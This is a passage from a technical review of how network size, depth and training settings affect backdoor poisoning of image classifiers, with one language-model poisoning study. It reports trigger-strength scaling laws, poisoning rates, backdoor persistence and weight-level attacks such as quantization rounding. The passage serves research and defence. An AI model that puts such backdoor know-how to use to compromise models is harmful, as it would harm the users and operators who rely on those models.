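Cinà and colleagues tested several types of simple classifier, all but one of them linear, on pairs of classes such as the digits 7 and 1 or airplanes and frogs. For the linear classifiers, they varied $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10,000. Weaker regularization and a larger share of poisoned samples both steepened the curves. At some settings, the classifiers were accurate on clean images and the backdoor remained ineffective. The weights of linear classifiers had to grow for them to learn the backdoor, whereas nonlinear classifiers were flexible enough to learn it with little growth.

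They describe these results as an effect of model complexity, which they vary through the regularization parameter $\lambda$ rather than network size. A linear classifier for digits of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights and one bias at every value of $\lambda$. The results support the idea that spare capacity matters, but they also show that parameter count can be a poor measure of it. A large network under strong regularization may have less usable capacity than a small one under weak regularization. Designers sometimes regularize their larger networks more, as Tan and Le did with dropout, so the effects of size and regularization could partly cancel.

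### The price of using fewer poisoned samples

An attacker who poisons fewer samples can try to make up for it with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, a paper from September 2026, worked out the rate of exchange for a model small enough to solve exactly. The data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction $p$ of one class, shifts those samples a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction, and gives them the other label. The classifier is a single neuron with a squared term:

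$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{q}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f(x)$ gives the label. The direction $u$ is the neuron's only feature, and $q$ sets how strongly the neuron responds to it. Seddik and Seddik compare two ways of learning. With fixed features, $q = 0$ removes the squared term, so training fits only a linear classifier. With learned features, $u$ aligns with the trigger and training also sets $q$.

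When features are fixed, the poisoned samples tilt the weights $w$ by an amount proportional to $p\alpha$. A triggered test image has itself moved a distance $\alpha$ along the trigger, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $p\alpha^2$. To keep the success rate constant, the attacker has to keep $p\alpha^2$ constant, which gives

$$\alpha \propto p^{-1/2}$$

When the feature is learned, $q$ grows in proportion to $p\alpha^2$. The neuron then multiplies $q$ by the square of the trigger's displacement, so the score changes by an amount proportional to $p\alpha^4$. The attacker now has to keep that product constant:

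$$\alpha \propto p^{-1/4}$$

If the attacker poisons one-hundredth as many samples, the trigger must be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times as strong with fixed features, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times as strong with learned features. The limiting formulas for small $p$ also give absolute strengths. The table lists these in standard deviations of the data along the trigger direction, assuming a clean accuracy of 93% and a target backdoor success rate of 90%.

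| Poisoned share of the attacked class | Strength with fixed features | Strength with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 5.95 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Feature learning makes the attack cheaper without raising its ceiling, which is about 98.5% in both cases.

Aligning $u$ with the trigger by hand is an idealisation, but a reasonable one. When Seddik and Seddik let training choose the direction, its overlap with the trigger ranged from 64% to 95% of the maximum. For $p = 1\%$, an overlap of roughly 32% is enough for the squared term to dominate. A fixed random direction would typically overlap by only about 2% in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, so it would hardly respond to the trigger.

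The experiments agree with the exponents, but they are limited evidence about real images. On synthetic data, with $p = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 5$, the backdoor success rate was 70% with learned features and 33% with fixed ones, at the same clean accuracy. On data based on handwritten digits, with $\alpha = 1$, the success rates were 97% and 15%. But the clean accuracies there were 97% and 85%, while the theory predicts equal accuracies, so the two classifiers probably differed in more than their response to the trigger. To compare theory with practice, Seddik and Seddik drew training points from Gaussian clouds fitted to the image classes rather than using the images directly. They also trained a neural network both ways, and a weaker trigger was enough when its features could change.

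Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply that a trigger is easiest to learn in directions where the data vary little, as Wang and colleagues also found. Seddik and Seddik's commentary mistakenly states the opposite.

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as an explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents reported to backdoor language models, but it explains only part of that finding. If the clean data grow 100-fold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the poisoned fraction $p$ falls about 100-fold and the trigger must be 3.2 times as strong. If the trigger is unchanged, the attacker needs the same poisoned fraction, and so 100 times as many poisoned samples. Manoj and Blum's bound allows a constant number because their learner must fit every training sample exactly. Seddik and Seddik's neuron minimises average squared error, so a large clean set can outweigh a few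 poisoned samples.

### Does the way a network learns matter more than its size?

In Seddik and Seddik's model, learned features make the network much easier to backdoor with no change in depth or width. Factors other than size could therefore make one network easier to backdoor than another. However, the model always has one neuron, so it cannot show whether size or learned features matter more.

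Under some common ways of scaling the initial weights, very wide networks change their features only slightly during training. If the exponents carry over to such networks, extra width would both add room for a backdoor and raise the trigger strength needed to plant it. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger image classifiers learn backdoors more readily on balance.

A second solvable theory from September 2026 does include a parameter count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much poisoning harms a language model's performance on clean data. Their result bears on the clean accuracy drop, not the backdoor success rate. In their theory, a regression that limits the influence of extreme values fits $P$ weights to $D$ samples, a few of which are extreme. For a small poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the harm is proportional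 to $\varepsilon^a$.

The exponent $a$ depends on the ratio $P/D$. In one worked case, $a$ is 1/2 if the ratio stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and 1 if samples vastly outnumber weights. Cutting the poison 100-fold then reduces the harm 10-fold in the first situation and 100-fold in the second. When there are few samples per weight, a single poisoned sample can overwhelm the clean ones that determine the same weight, whereas many clean samples would dilute it. Doubling both the weights and the data leaves the exponent unchanged, so in this theory a larger model is more exposed only if its data do not grow with it.

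Halder and colleagues also trained language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and fitted the harm to $C\varepsilon^a$. Both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more harm, but a higher $a$ means less harm at low poisoning rates, so poisoning did not necessarily harm the larger models more. The larger models were also trained on more text, with the amount rising from 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Since $C$ and $a$ changed during the training of a single model, the trend could come from longer training as well as size.

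## Backdoor experiments on image classifiers of different sizes

In theory, a larger network has more capacity to learn a backdoor, but it does not necessarily learn it from fewer examples. Most experiments compare well-known networks that differ in many ways besides size. A few test the effect of size better by comparing larger and smaller versions of one design, but their results disagree.

### Four standard networks and 11,120 backdoors

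Abad and colleagues ran the largest comparison of well-known networks, training 11,120 backdoored networks and 60 clean ones. They started with AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, then retrained them on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. Most triggers were plain squares 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, or about 5 to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, which they enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels. They tried up to three colours and five positions, and trained five networks for each combination.

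VGG-19 was the most vulnerable network in most settings, especially on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet was the least vulnerable on all three tasks. The difference between VGG-19 and the other networks was clearest at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. With more poisoned images, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet reached similar backdoor success rates. Abad and colleagues attribute this order to capacity. They argue that VGG-19 has the most neurons of the four, so it can store more patterns, even from a very small part of the training data. They conclude that large models with high capacity are more vulnerable.

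The sizes of the four networks don't support this explanation well. ResNet-152 is eight times as deep as VGG-19 but was no more vulnerable. GoogLeNet has about a ninth of AlexNet's parameters but learned triggers more easily. VGG-19 has the most parameters, but ResNet-152 has more neurons. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the convolutional layers of VGG-19 have about 14.9 million neurons, while those of ResNet-152 have about 22.6 million.

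### How many weights could learn the backdoor?

Most of these parameters also stayed fixed while the networks learned the backdoor. In VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers could change. Batch normalisation has two trainable numbers per channel, a scale and an offset. In AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, all three fully connected layers could change. For a task with ten classes, the standard layer sizes give these counts:

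| Network | Trained parameters | Where most of them are | Vulnerability in most settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.6 million | Fully connected layers | Lowest |
| ResNet-152 | 172,000 | Batch normalisation | Intermediate |
| VGG-19 | 52,000 | Last layer | Highest |
| GoogLeNet | 25,000 | Batch normalisation | Intermediate |

AlexNet was the hardest network to attack, although it had about a thousand times as many trained parameters as VGG-19. The ease of learning a backdoor therefore did not simply increase with the number of trained parameters. Abad and colleagues contradict themselves on whether AlexNet's convolutional layers stayed frozen, but this matters little for the parameter count, because training those layers too would raise it only to about 57 million.

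They treated AlexNet differently because training only its last layer gave a backdoor success rate of almost 0%. They then unfroze further layers one at a time, working back from the output, and the rate jumped once all three fully connected layers were trainable. The number of trained parameters rose from about 41,000 to 54.6 million, while AlexNet's depth, width and total parameter count stayed the same. Within this one network, training more parameters did make the backdoor easier to learn.

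However, trainable capacity does not explain why VGG-19 learned the backdoor and AlexNet did not. For ten classes, both have 40,960 weights in the last layer, and little else was trained. One possible reason for the difference is that their frozen layers compute different features. Another is batch normalisation, which allowed training to adjust the strength of every channel in VGG-19. Training could turn a channel's faint response to a black square into a strong signal. That would fit the theory of Seddik and Seddik, in which a network that can change its features learns a much weaker trigger than one that cannot.

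Abad and colleagues also doubt that small capacity is the whole reason for AlexNet's resistance. They suspect that dropout contributes, since it comes before the fully connected layers in AlexNet and after them in VGG-19. They did not test this and say they are unsure of it.

The choice of trigger changed the results about as much as the choice of network. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, enlarging a black square in the corner from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet-152's backdoor success rate from 40% to more than 90%. On MNIST, AlexNet's rate stayed at about 10% for the two smaller squares, which probably means the backdoor failed, but reached 80% in some settings with the largest square. The ranking of the networks also depended on the trigger. With small squares in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, the rate was around 10% for all four networks except AlexNet.

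### Larger and smaller versions of one design

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested size more directly. Their classifiers learn from captioned images instead of labelled ones. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each caption. Training brings each image's embedding close to its caption's. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with the embeddings of phrases that name the possible classes and picks the closest. Each poisoned sample is a picture with a small patch, paired with a caption that mentions the target class. When 300 of the 3 million training samples were poisoned (0.01%), the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time.

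Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models per setting to measure that rate, which would have been too expensive for a comparison of many sizes. For the size comparison they used a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score. If a backdoor works, any two pictures with the patch have similar embeddings, whatever else they show. The z-score measures how unusual this similarity is:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity of patched pairs} - \text{mean similarity of ordinary pairs}}{\text{standard deviation among ordinary pairs}}$$

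The researchers interpret the score as the number of standard deviations by which the patch raises the average similarity between embeddings, although their printed formula divides by the variance. A score near zero means that the patch does not make the embeddings more alike. In one set of backdoored models, the average similarity was 0.1 for ordinary pairs and 0.78 for patched ones, a difference of about five standard deviations.

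They trained eight models at each size:

| Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The backdoor never worked |
| 5 million | Scores varied widely, from 0.3 in some models to 5.4 in others |
| 30 million | Every model scored between 5.1 and 5.9 |

This is the clearest evidence that a larger image classifier learns a backdoor more readily. A single model with 5 million parameters could have supported either conclusion. Even eight runs are few, since eight failures out of eight are compatible with a true success probability as high as about 31%.

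The larger models were also more accurate, so the smallest ones may have learned little in general, including the backdoor. An experimenter could check this by stopping a large model's training when its accuracy matches that of a fully trained small model, then comparing their z-scores. Carlini and Terzis describe their models by parameter count alone, so the result doesn't separate the effects of depth and width. It also covers only models with up to 30 million parameters. Scores at that size were already uniformly high, so a further increase might make little difference.

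The trend is less regular in ordinary classifiers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared ResNet-50, NASNet and the smaller NASNet-Mobile. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions of these networks on photographs of five kinds of flower or on CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced 10% of the images in the target class, which is about 2% of the flower images and 1% of CIFAR-10. The table averages the backdoor success rate over four triggers: a black square in a fixed position, the same square in random positions, a faint wave pattern, and a faint pattern along directions in which the training images vary least. The parameter counts are for the standard versions of the networks.

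| Network | Parameters | Average success, flowers | Average success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Mobile | 5 million | 19% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 47% | 70% |
| NASNet | 89 million | 37% | 49% |

The two NASNets are the fairer comparison because they share a design. The larger one, NASNet, was about twice as vulnerable as NASNet-Mobile on flowers, but slightly less vulnerable on CIFAR-10. Length of training does not explain the result on flowers. Truong and colleagues stopped training each network when its accuracy no longer improved, and NASNet-Mobile trained for an average of 26.5 passes through the data, against 17.4 for NASNet.

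ResNet-50 was the most vulnerable on both tasks, although its parameter count lies between those of NASNet-Mobile and NASNet. It also had the lowest accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, at about 74%, compared with 93% for NASNet and 87% for NASNet-Mobile, so it was not simply better at learning in general.

Truong and colleagues also changed the training method while keeping the network the same. A form of regularization that groups the internal representations of images by class cut ResNet-50's average backdoor success rate on flowers from 82% to 51%, over 50 runs per method. This 31-point drop is about as large as the gap between ResNet-50 and NASNet-Mobile on the same images. Differences in training method between small and large networks could therefore easily produce an apparent size effect this large.

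One of their results also seems to conflict with the theory that a trigger is easiest to learn along directions in which ordinary images vary little. The pattern built from those directions was the least effective trigger on CIFAR-10 in all three networks, with success rates between 6% and 55%. This is not a strict test of the theory, because the four triggers differed in size and visibility as well as direction.

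### Recent results for deeper ResNets

Two recent studies compared ResNets of different depth and found opposite effects. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, studied universal backdoors, which have a separate trigger for every class. On ImageNet this means 1,000 barely visible patterns, each of which should send any picture to its own class. They also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. The backdoor success rates were:

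| Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

ResNet-50 learned the triggers better from few examples. At eight images per class its lead disappeared, probably because both networks were close to the highest rate the triggers could achieve. Lin and colleagues also give a lower figure, 91.3%, for ResNet-18 at this poisoning rate, which would leave ResNet-50 about 2.5 points ahead. They designed the triggers with a ResNet-18, which should have helped the attack on ResNet-18 if it helped either.

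The comparison does not isolate depth, because ResNet-50 also has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-18, a different type of block, and higher accuracy on clean images (about 75% against 70%). The vision transformer's low rates are not good evidence about size either, because the triggers were fitted to a convolutional network and the transformer was only about 61% accurate on clean images.

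Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, found that a deeper ResNet was harder to backdoor. Quantization stores each weight of a trained network with fewer bits so that the network fits on a small device. Each weight must be rounded up or down, and an attacker who controls the rounding can use it to plant a backdoor. The network never learns the trigger from poisoned data, so how easily it learns rare patterns does not affect the attack.

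On CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights, this attack had a success rate of 87.77% on ResNet-18 and 70.76% on ResNet-34 with the same settings. ResNet-34 has more layers of the same widths, so both depth and parameter count increase. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortcuts in ResNets, which allow part of the signal to bypass the altered weights. Both networks have shortcuts, so this explanation holds only if their effect builds up over more layers.

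Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost attack success on ResNet-34 by adjusting the settings, which raised the success rate to 86.86% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.12%. Adjusting the settings also helped on ResNet-18, where the best result was a 96.98% success rate with an accuracy loss of 0.55%. With favourable settings for both networks, the success rate was therefore still about 10 points lower on the deeper one.

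The attack's success rate shows no simple relation to size across architectures. On the 4-bit CIFAR-10 task, it was above 99.8% for both VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, although the transformer has about half as many parameters as ResNet-18. When Chen and colleagues attacked versions of these networks trained on ImageNet, the rates were 99.84% for ResNet-18, 100% for VGG-16 and 99.99% for the transformer, so the gap on CIFAR-10 is not a fixed property of the architectures.

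### Does a larger network need more poisoned images?

Larger networks are usually trained on more images, which could dilute the poisoned ones. Carlini and Terzis varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million captioned images for the same model. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor's strength hardly changed as the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed strong up to a million training images and weakened at 2 and 3 million. Clean data can dilute a backdoor, but only when the number of poisoned images is close to the minimum needed for the backdoor to work.

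The evidence on much larger models comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 were not. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models trained on more text were therefore no safer from a fixed number of poisoned documents, though this does not show that they need fewer. It also does not isolate the effect of size, because larger models may learn from fewer examples while the additional clean text dilutes the poison, and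 the two effects could cancel. A smaller experiment suggests that dilution was weak, because halving or doubling the text for the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters made little difference.

In both the image and language experiments, the number of poisoned samples often predicts an attack's success better than the poisoning rate does. However, Carlini and Terzis varied image model size and dataset size in separate experiments, so their results don't establish that a constant number of poisoned samples would still suffice if both grew together.

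### How long a backdoor lasts

A larger network could also be more vulnerable because it keeps a backdoor for longer. Truong and colleagues tested this by training their backdoored networks further on a smaller set of clean images. For the black square in a fixed position, the backdoor success rates before and after were:

| Network | Flowers, before | Flowers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
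|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Mobile | 33% | 5% | 67% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% | 74% | 4% |
| NASNet | 65% | 18% | 74% | 9% |

NASNet, the largest network, retained the most of its backdoor on both tasks. On flowers, its remaining 18% is well above the 3% or so expected from ordinary mistakes, assuming its errors on clean images (about 13%) were spread evenly over the four wrong classes. By the same calculation, NASNet-Mobile's remaining 5% is about the level of chance. But NASNet-Mobile also started with the weakest backdoor on flowers, so this comparison is little evidence of how quickly it loses a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, NASNet and ResNet-50 started from the same rate and ended only 5 percentage points apart.

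The settings used for later training may matter more than the choice of network. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared network on their own data and a central server combines their updates. If some participants plant a backdoor and then leave, the honest participants' training gradually erases it. Lachnit and Karame measure the backdoor's lifespan as the number of training rounds for which its success rate stays above 50%.

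They repeated a published attack in which the honest participants' learning rate, the size of each training step, dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant learning rate, the attack's lifespan fell by up to 79%, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell by up to 9.7%. Choosing the settings more carefully reduced the same attack's lifespan by 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Neither result required changing the network's size.

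These effects are large enough to hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. If an experimenter trains a small network and a large one with the same learning rate, that rate may suit one of them better, and the mismatch could cause the difference in lifespan. Lachnit and Karame also argue that networks that memorize their training data are more vulnerable than those that learn general patterns. A large network trained on enough varied data with suitable settings does not necessarily memorize more than a small one.

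### The cost in accuracy on ordinary images

If small networks lack the capacity for both the backdoor and the ordinary task, they should show the largest clean accuracy drops. Abad and colleagues found only small drops on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at most 0.8 points even with 2% of the images poisoned. On MNIST, VGG-19's average accuracy rose slightly, though by less than the variation between runs. The differences were larger on TinyImageNet:

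| Network | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy with 2% poisoned | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.73% | 20.89% | 0.84 | 3.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 70.07% | 69.79% | 0.28 | 0.4% |
| VGG-19 | 72.66% | 72.33% | 0.33 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.96% | 81.90% | 2.06 | 2.5% |

ResNet-152 lost the most points of accuracy, and AlexNet lost the most relative to its starting accuracy. Neither measure follows parameter count, since AlexNet and ResNet-152 have nearly the same number of parameters, and VGG-19, with more than twice as many, lost little by either measure. ResNet-152's loss may be specific to this task, because on CIFAR-10 it lost only 0.32 points, less than AlexNet or GoogLeNet.

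AlexNet's figures need extra caution. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet is so low partly because Abad and colleagues unfroze more of its layers to make the backdoor work. With those layers frozen, it reached about 46%. Its clean baseline also averages only five networks, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, not much less than the measured loss of 0.84. VGG-19 is hard to compare because Abad and colleagues switched it to a different training algorithm on TinyImageNet, where the usual one gave an accuracy of only about 37%.

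At very low poisoning rates, the loss of accuracy can disappear. Lin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69.71% for a clean ResNet-18 and between 69.66% and 69.72% for backdoored ones, even though the latter had learned triggers for all 1,000 classes. A fairly small network evidently had enough capacity to learn 1,000 additional rules without becoming measurably less accurate.

Backdoors that an attacker places directly in the weights can reduce accuracy much more, and the loss varies sharply between architectures. When Chen and colleagues applied their rounding attack to 8-bit networks on TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5% for ResNet-18 and from 50.7% to 41.1% for VGG-16, but rose from 73.7% to 74.7% for the small vision transformer. Rounding moves each weight less with 8 bits than with 4, so the attacker has to control more of the weights to achieve the same effect, which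 reduced the accuracy of the two convolutional networks.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, also planted backdoors without poisoned data. They changed weights in the final fully connected layers of a trained network and added random noise to hide the change. They tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and ViT-Small, a vision transformer with about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18. The table shows the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, over ten runs.

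| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| ViT-Small | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

ViT-Small lost the least accuracy on every task, and its backdoor was no weaker than those in the other models. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was 99.6% for ViT-Small, 99.5% for the small convolutional network and 93.5% for ResNet-18. There is no reliable difference in accuracy loss between the two convolutional networks, because the accuracy of their backdoored versions varied by several points from run to run.

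ViT-Small's small losses could come from its size, design or training. It had the highest clean accuracy of the three on every task, between 96.9% and 98.0%. If it also scored the correct labels above the others by wider margins, the changes to its weights would have made fewer of its correct predictions wrong.

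## How depth and width could amplify or damp a change in the image

Each layer of a network can magnify a change in the image, and these magnifications multiply, which suggests that changes should disrupt deeper networks more. This argument is valid, but it gives only an upper limit on the total magnification, and for most deep networks that limit is far too high to be informative.

### The product argument

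The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. In symbols, it is the smallest number $\text{Lip}(f)$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \text{Lip}(f)\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs, where the bars stand for the Euclidean norm. Suppose that $f$ computes the class scores and has a Lipschitz constant of 3. A perturbation of norm 0.1 then moves the list of scores by at most 0.3, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.42$. If the top score leads by more than that, the label cannot change.

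A network applies its layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$ in turn, so a change can grow at each step:

$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \text{Lip}(f_1) \times \text{Lip}(f_2) \times \dots \times \text{Lip}(f_L)$$

For an ordinary layer, each factor is at most the spectral norm of the layer's weights, which is the largest factor by which they can stretch any list of numbers. Replacing negative numbers with zero does not raise this limit, because it never moves two numbers further apart. A disturbance that starts in a changed weight is multiplied in the same way.

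If every layer has a gain of 1.05, the bound on the whole network's gain is about 2.7 after 20 layers and about 130 after 100. With a gain of 0.95 per layer, the bound is about 0.36 after 20 layers and 0.006 after 100. This damping also shrinks the difference between a cat and a dog, which the classifier needs. A last layer could scale the scores back up, but it would magnify the perturbation by the same factor.

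The bound depends heavily on how large the weights are. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, computed bounds for random weights with a variance of 1, and found that they rose exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for random Gaussian weights of any size. If layer $i$ has $h_i$ neurons and weights with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

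$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} \left(\sqrt{h_{i-1}} + \sqrt{h_i}\right)\sigma_i$$

With 100 neurons in every layer and $\sigma_i = 1$, each layer contributes a factor of 20. Networks normally start with much smaller weights. Under He initialization, a standard scheme, the variance of the weights is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, so the factor is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$ at any width, as long as all layers are equally wide. Even so, the bound after 20 layers is $2^{30}$, about a billion.

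### Why the product overstates the effect

A change grows by the full product of the layers' Lipschitz constants only if it reaches each layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged.

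For very wide random networks, the true worst case is now known. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied a variant of He initialization without biases. With $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers, they proved that the Lipschitz constant is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sqrt{d \,\ln(eL)}$$

Going from 10 hidden layers to 100 raises this by about 30%, while the product bound, at 2.8 per layer, would rise by a factor of about $10^{40}$.

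The theorem covers only very large widths, of the order of $dL^6\ln(eL)$, which is about ten billion neurons per layer for CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers. With random biases, the upper limit grows faster, roughly as the square root of depth, but still far more slowly than the product.

Trained networks also seem to fall far below the bound. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product with a lower limit. They computed the most that a tiny change could be magnified at each of many training images, and took the largest of these values as the lower limit. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower limit. The product was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

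The true maximum magnification is probably much nearer the lower limit. On a toy problem with two inputs, Khromov and Singh could check a million points across the whole input space. The largest magnification they found was 144, against a lower limit of 136 and a product of 389. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, blending the images with the highest magnifications raised the values by less than a factor of two. That search covered only a small part of the space of possible images, so values could be higher elsewhere.

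### Shortcuts and normalization

A residual block adds its input $x$ to the output of a side branch $g(x)$, so its gain is at most $1 + \text{Lip}(g)$. If the branch has a gain of 0.05, the block magnifies a change by at most 1.05 and never shrinks one below 0.95 of its size. Shortcuts therefore prevent strong damping, but the bound still grows with depth, reaching about 130 for 100 such blocks. The bound levels off if deeper networks have weaker branches, though ordinary ResNets do not enforce this. With $B$ blocks and a gain of $1/B$ in each branch, it is $(1 + 1/B)^B$, which stays below 2.72 at any depth.

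Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale. Both numbers are fixed after training, so the layer multiplies any change in a channel by a constant. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 magnifies a change tenfold before the learned scale acts on it.

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Schoenholz, 2019) proves that batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no shortcut connections. These gradients measure how strongly the output responds to changes in earlier layers. Adjusting the variance of the initial weights does not remove the growth, though a single training step greatly reduces the spread of gradient sizes.

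In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez and Immer (2023) avoided this growth by constructing a batch-normalized network whose gradients stay bounded at any depth. They proved this for layers without a nonlinear activation, and found in experiments that gradients also stayed bounded with some nonlinear activations.

### Average sensitivity and the initial weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, replaced the worst case with an average. They add random noise to an image $x$, drawn uniformly from all changes of norm up to $\epsilon$, and measure the resulting change in the scores:

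$$\mathcal{P}(f, \epsilon) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(x)^\top (x - \hat x)\big\|$$

$\hat x$ is the noisy image, and $\nabla f(x)$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. The average is over images, noise and random initial weights. Zhu and colleagues call this quantity perturbation stability, but "average sensitivity" describes it better because a larger value means a less stable network.

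Their main theorem is an upper bound for fully connected networks with $L$ layers, $m$ neurons per hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs. It depends on the initialization. NTK initialization comes from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks. It uses the same hidden-layer weights as He initialization but scales the first and last layers differently. Without constant factors, the bounds are:

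| Initialization | Variance of hidden weights | Bound on $\mathcal{P}/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/m$ | $\left(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{o/d}\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^{L-2}$ |
| He | $2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{o/d}$ |
| NTK | $2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3} + 1$ |

Width appears only in the term $\sqrt m\,e^{-m/L^3}$. The square root dominates in narrow networks and the exponential in wide ones, so the term first rises and then falls. Its logarithm is $\tfrac12\ln m - m/L^3$, which has a slope of $1/(2m) - 1/L^3$. The slope is zero at

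$$m = \frac{L^3}{2}$$

For ten layers, the He bound peaks at a width of 500 neurons, although the constants omitted from the theorem could move the peak. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $o = 10$, as for CIFAR-10, the bound is 5.2 at a width of 100, 7.8 at 500, 0.33 at 5,000 and 0.06 at 10,000. Beyond 10,000 neurons, extra width makes almost no difference.

The effect of depth depends on the initialization because of what happens to a change in each hidden layer. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes half of the squared size of a change on average. He initialization doubles the squared size first, so the average stays the same from layer to layer. LeCun initialization does not, so the change shrinks by a factor of $1/\sqrt2$ in each hidden layer after the first. At $L = 10$ the factor is

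$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^{8} = \frac{1}{16}$$

Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps exponentially under LeCun initialization and hurts polynomially under the other two. At a fixed width, the formula gives a less regular picture:

| Layers (width 500) | He bound | LeCun bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 34 | 0.07 |

Under LeCun initialization, the bound rises about tenfold between 5 and 10 layers because the width term grows faster than the damping factor shrinks. At greater depths, the damping outweighs that growth and the bound falls.

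The damping also doesn't make labels more stable before training. These networks have no biases, so halving the variance of every weight multiplies all the scores by the same number. A LeCun network and a He network that start from the same random draw therefore label each image identically, whether or not it is perturbed. The LeCun network's scores move less, but the gaps between them are smaller in the same proportion. Training can make the two networks' labels differ, and Zhu and colleagues note that deep LeCun networks are hard to train because the signal fades.

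### How far the Zhu bound reaches

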